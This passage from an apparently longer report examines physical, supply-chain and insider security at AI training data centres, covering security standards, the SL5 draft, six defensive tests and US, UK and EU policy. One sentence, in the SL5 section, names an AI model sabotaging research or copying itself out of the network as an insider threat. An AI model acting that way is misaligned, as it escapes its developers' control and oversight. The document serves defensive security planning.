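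Most gaps appear where one company's responsibility ends and another's begins. When a server arrives, the seller can point to its seals, the carrier to a signed delivery note and the landlord to a visitor log. All three have done their jobs, yet nobody may have opened the case to inspect the hardware. Similarly, a cooling contractor may keep a remote connection that the landlord approved years ago and the developer doesn't know about.

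Under what cloud companies call "shared responsibility", the company secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its data and accounts. In September 2026, Amazon customers who had kept data only in Bahrain saw how important the customer's share can be.

Listing the threats and naming the person responsible for each can reveal such gaps. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends mapping threats across six layers: hardware, networks and storage, models and data, software, physical access, and geopolitics. A threat with no name beside it is a gap, and one with two names may be too, if each person thinks the other is dealing with it.

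### Why each organisation spends too little

Suppose that better access controls for a hall cost the landlord $2 million a year and lower the yearly chance of a theft of model weights by one percentage point. As in the earlier example, a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the public $9 billion, and the landlord would lose a tenant worth $50 million. On average, the controls save the landlord $500,000 a year, the developer $10 million and the public $90 million. The total savings are about 50 times the cost of the controls, but a landlord that considers only its own losses won't buy them.

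The developer can pay for the controls or write them into the lease. It could also make the landlord liable for a theft, but buying the controls would make sense for the landlord only if its own loss exceeded $200 million, and few landlords would sign such a clause. Carriers have the same problem. American trucking companies commonly carry $100,000 of insurance per load, less than 1% of the reported value of the servers that vanished from Oakland.

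Contracts can't close the whole gap. If the controls cost $15 million a year, the developer wouldn't want them either, although the public would still gain far more than they cost. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that slows its research to improve security may fall behind one that doesn't. For this reason, voluntary commitments are unlikely to be enough, according to a RAND study of how governments could promote better security.

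### Existing standards

A contract or a law needs a standard to refer to, and the common ones fit training clusters badly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, surveyed the most widely used standards in its gap analysis *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Several come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, and the security requirements in SP 800-53 and SP 800-171. The others include the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the auditing scheme SOC 2 and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The foundation found that many of the controls in these standards remain essential, but that none of the standards was designed for AI training.

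The chips in a training cluster exchange too much data for ordinary defences, which inspect data as it enters or leaves a network or crosses an internal boundary. If 100,000 chips each have a connection of 400 gigabits a second, they can exchange 40,000 terabits a second. An operator using firewalls that each inspect one terabit a second would need 40,000 firewalls to inspect it all.

The standards also give too little attention to checkpoints, and their advice on responding to an intrusion takes little account of the cost of stopping a cluster during an investigation. Few deal with the signals that electronics give off, except in classified buildings. They also expect buyers to press suppliers for better security, which is difficult when only a few companies make the hardware.

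The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's list of security controls. An overlay keeps the existing list and states which controls apply, how to interpret them and what to add. The operator would start from NIST's set for high-impact systems and record where the chips' internal network and the management network need different controls. For example, the overlay might replace inspection of internal traffic with a requirement that every chip run only signed programs. The foundation also recommends treating checkpoint stores and the management network as the most sensitive systems on the site, and agreeing on names for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning.

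This is a sensible way to start, because auditors already know SP 800-53. However, the analysis covers only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant. A developer that rents its cluster must also decide whether the landlord, the cloud operator or its own staff should carry out each control.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from NIST by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), examines the computing environment, which it divides into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It leaves the building, operational technology, supply chain and staff to a related initiative. An earlier preliminary NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, offers voluntary guidance on AI and cybersecurity in general. According to this draft, NIST is also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems.

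### The SL5 standard as a document

The draft standard for Security Level 5 is already an overlay on SP 800-53. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026. Its six authors are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a contributor listed only as Guy. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the acknowledgements this does not mean they endorse the whole text.

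The draft covers ten families of controls, including access and supply chains, and focuses on requirements that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs many other controls, which later versions will map from existing government standards. Meeting every requirement in version 0.1 would therefore not be enough to reach SL5. The draft also counts an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the network as a kind of insider, but contains no measures specific to that threat.

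The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. That period begins only after years of preparing new chips, shielded halls and a vetted workforce. The institute thinks SL5 will probably not be ready before AI systems can automate AI research if the present course continues. That is a serious weakness, because the draft names a developer approaching this point as a primary case for SL5.

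Three open questions could change the design. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker, or whether long-distance links between sites can be protected from state attackers.

Another question, raised in an appendix, is who should certify the building. The draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager do it, but leaves open how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. It gives much less, because either one works for a company that has already paid for the building and wants to use it. An outside accreditor would need clearance and would know a great deal about the site, but that seems a smaller risk than letting the company judge itself.

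### What developers claim

Developers publish more about their intentions than about their present defences. Anthropic, which has been more specific than most, announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on outgoing data. It said the controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and its policy at the time did not cover insiders recruited by a state. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels for models with particular capabilities, but these recommendations do not show which level the company has reached.

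Outside auditors check some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which are evidence that they manage passwords, staff access and incidents in an orderly way. But each company chooses which systems the audit covers, and the gap analysis found that neither scheme was designed for training clusters. A certificate for a chatbot service is therefore little evidence that the checkpoints saved during training are secure.

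Outsiders have mostly had to guess where AI companies fall on RAND's security scale. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met SL3. Thiergart's estimate eight months later was a little more favourable, but neither author had audited the companies.

### Six tests

A developer can learn more by testing its defences than by collecting certificates. The tests below cover hardware, then sites, then people. Somebody who does not report to the head of security should choose the dates and samples.

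The first test is to trace one shipment. The tester picks a server already in use and gives the companies involved a day to reconstruct its journey: every handover, the seal numbers, the serial numbers and the firmware check on arrival. If they can, the records exist and people can find them. The test does not show whether thieves could have taken the load or whether an inspector would have recognised an altered part. The result is suspect if the supplier chose the server or somebody filled in all the forms in the same hour. In a harder version, the tester includes a wrong serial number in a real delivery to see whether the receiving staff object.

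Next, testers try to enter the site with the written permission of everyone who controls it. In 2019 the Iowa state courts hired two testers to break into a county-owned courthouse. Nobody had told the county sheriff, who arrested them, and prosecutors took more than four months to drop the charges. A developer that rents its data hall could easily repeat this mistake.

A few failed break-in tests are weak evidence that a site is secure. If guards stop all ten of ten independent attempts, the true chance of getting in could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 attempts, all of them stopped. Even then, the tests don't cover guards who have been bribed or threatened. If the guards knew the date, or the testers weren't allowed to try the loading dock, the result is worth very little.

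The third test rehearses the loss of a site. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres, suggests testing whether dispatchers can reach the right person at 2 a.m. and whether crews can get through the gate. He also wants the exercise to include a scenario in which restoring service would destroy evidence, and wants a named person to fix each problem by a deadline. The article warns that nobody can tell from a company's plan whether the local police have enough officers.

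A successful rehearsal shows that people can find one another and know who decides. A rehearsal was probably for show if it took place in office hours with working telephones and produced no list of failures. The operator has to switch off a real data hall to learn whether the equipment works. Neither exercise reproduces the loss of several sites in one week or a two-year wait for a transformer.

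The fourth test is to restore a model from its off-site copy. People who do not run the main cluster should load it on different machines, obtain the keys from their separate holders, resume training and compare the results with the original run. If this takes two days, the idle time would cost about $9 million for the example cluster. A pass shows that the copy is complete and the keys work, but not that the model was sound when it was copied, since a sabotaged checkpoint would also restore normally. The test is too easy if staff restore only a small sample file, or take the key from a system that would be destroyed along with the site.

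In an insider exercise, a few executives and a lawyer arrange for an employee in an ordinary job to try to copy a decoy file and obtain an improper approval. The employee should change the file's format first, as Ding allegedly did at Google. The exercise proves nothing if the monitoring team knows the decoy's name beforehand. If colleagues or software stop the employee, the controls work against someone with that level of access and skill. The exercise doesn't test how much the employee could give away in conversation.

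It is better not to test staff with fake bribes, because people who suspect a trick may stop reporting real offers. Instead, a volunteer can report an invented offer, and the company can measure how long he waits for help.

Finally, the developer audits its list of suppliers by comparing it with invoices, visitor records and remote-access logs to find any company missing from the list. Free software such as LiteLLM needs a separate search because it would not appear on an invoice.

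Two independent searches also allow an estimate of what both have missed:

total missing ≈ (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

If invoices reveal 20 unlisted suppliers, access logs reveal 15, and 10 appear in both, there are about 30 unlisted suppliers in total. The two searches have found 25 of them, so about five have yet to be found. Even a complete list doesn't show how secure each supplier is. It is a bad sign if every supplier answers yes to everything on its questionnaire, or if no supplier has ever been dropped or had its access restricted.

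### Critical-infrastructure status

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators closer support from the government and its security agencies, but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add duties for data centres of one megawatt or more, with a higher threshold for those that serve only the company that runs them.

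The United States has no equivalent designation. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the president designate the whole AI sector, including models, data centres, chip production and the services that deliver AI to customers.

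ARI applies a four-part test from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The assets must form a coherent sector, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and coordination must help. The case for designation is strong on the last two points, but weaker on disruption for a site that only trains models. The proposed sector may also be too broad for one agency, because it would include power and communications equipment built for AI. Designation would mostly improve coordination, so ARI also asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines.

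A narrower U.S. House bill, the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), would give CISA 180 days to identify the data centres that should count as critical infrastructure and send Congress a strategy for defending them. CISA would have to consider their power and water supplies, especially overhead lines and substations, and the safety of people living nearby. The sponsor's announcement, *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026), says some of his constituents live within 100 feet of a data centre.

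The bill places no duties on operators, and its strategy concerns "external breaches", which leaves out insiders. As of late July, the bill had not advanced since it was referred to a subcommittee on 8 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026). It will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

Another proposal, a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, would let private operators own anti-drone weapons. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that it could cover AI data centres if the Department of Homeland Security designated them high-risk sites. A critic quoted in the article objects to giving such powers to companies with "minimal public accountability". The objection is reasonable, since a missed shot or a jammed signal could harm people outside the site.

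### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order states that US policy is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it sets no requirements for data-centre sites, cargo or developers' staff. It orders a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

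The order also creates a clearing house to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, which addresses the underspending on shared software described earlier.

The framework section does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

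### European requests and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about these protections and to fine developers that give false or incomplete answers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These requests are the closest the law comes to an outside check, although the Commission sees mainly what the developer has written down.

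Several rules also require companies to report incidents:

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Most larger cloud and data-centre companies | Significant incident affecting their services | 24 hours |
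| UK bill, as introduced | Data centres above the threshold | Significant incident | 24 hours |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incident that they judge material to investors | 4 business days |

California's definition counts theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a spy who merely copied a model would not trigger a report on that ground. Hijacking a truckload of servers would not by itself trigger any rule in the table. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, a 2022 American law would require organisations in critical-infrastructure sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The dispute over status affects which AI companies the law would cover.

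### Objections to mandates, and the cost of secrecy

According to RAND, the main objections to compulsory security are that strict rules could limit innovation, shut out small firms and make American companies less competitive. The concern about small firms is the easiest to answer, because a rule can apply only to developers who use more than a certain amount of computation for training. Belfield expected such rules to cover five to ten of the largest companies, and suggested that governments give access to advanced chips only to companies that comply. The harm to research is harder to avoid, so rules should require a result, such as that no one can copy the weights in less than a month, and let the developer choose the method.

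Inspections also create a risk, because a regulator that holds every developer's security plans is an attractive target. The theft of personnel records described earlier shows that governments lose secrets too. Inspectors could read the most sensitive plans on the developer's premises and take away only their own conclusions.

Secrecy does more harm when there is no outside check. Nobody can compare developers, insurers can't price the risk, and a company can hide a weak defence by calling it confidential. Local officials may not know enough about a site to plan for a fire there. The proposed No Secrets for Data Centers Act targets nondisclosure agreements that hide project details from the public, according to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's sponsor also wants to ban secrecy agreements with public officials.

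A developer can publish much of what outsiders need to know about its security without helping attackers. It can reveal which class of attacker it claims to stop, who tested the claim and when, and how many serious problems remain unfixed after their deadline. It can keep floor plans, shipping routes and the names of key staff secret, since publishing those would help attackers.
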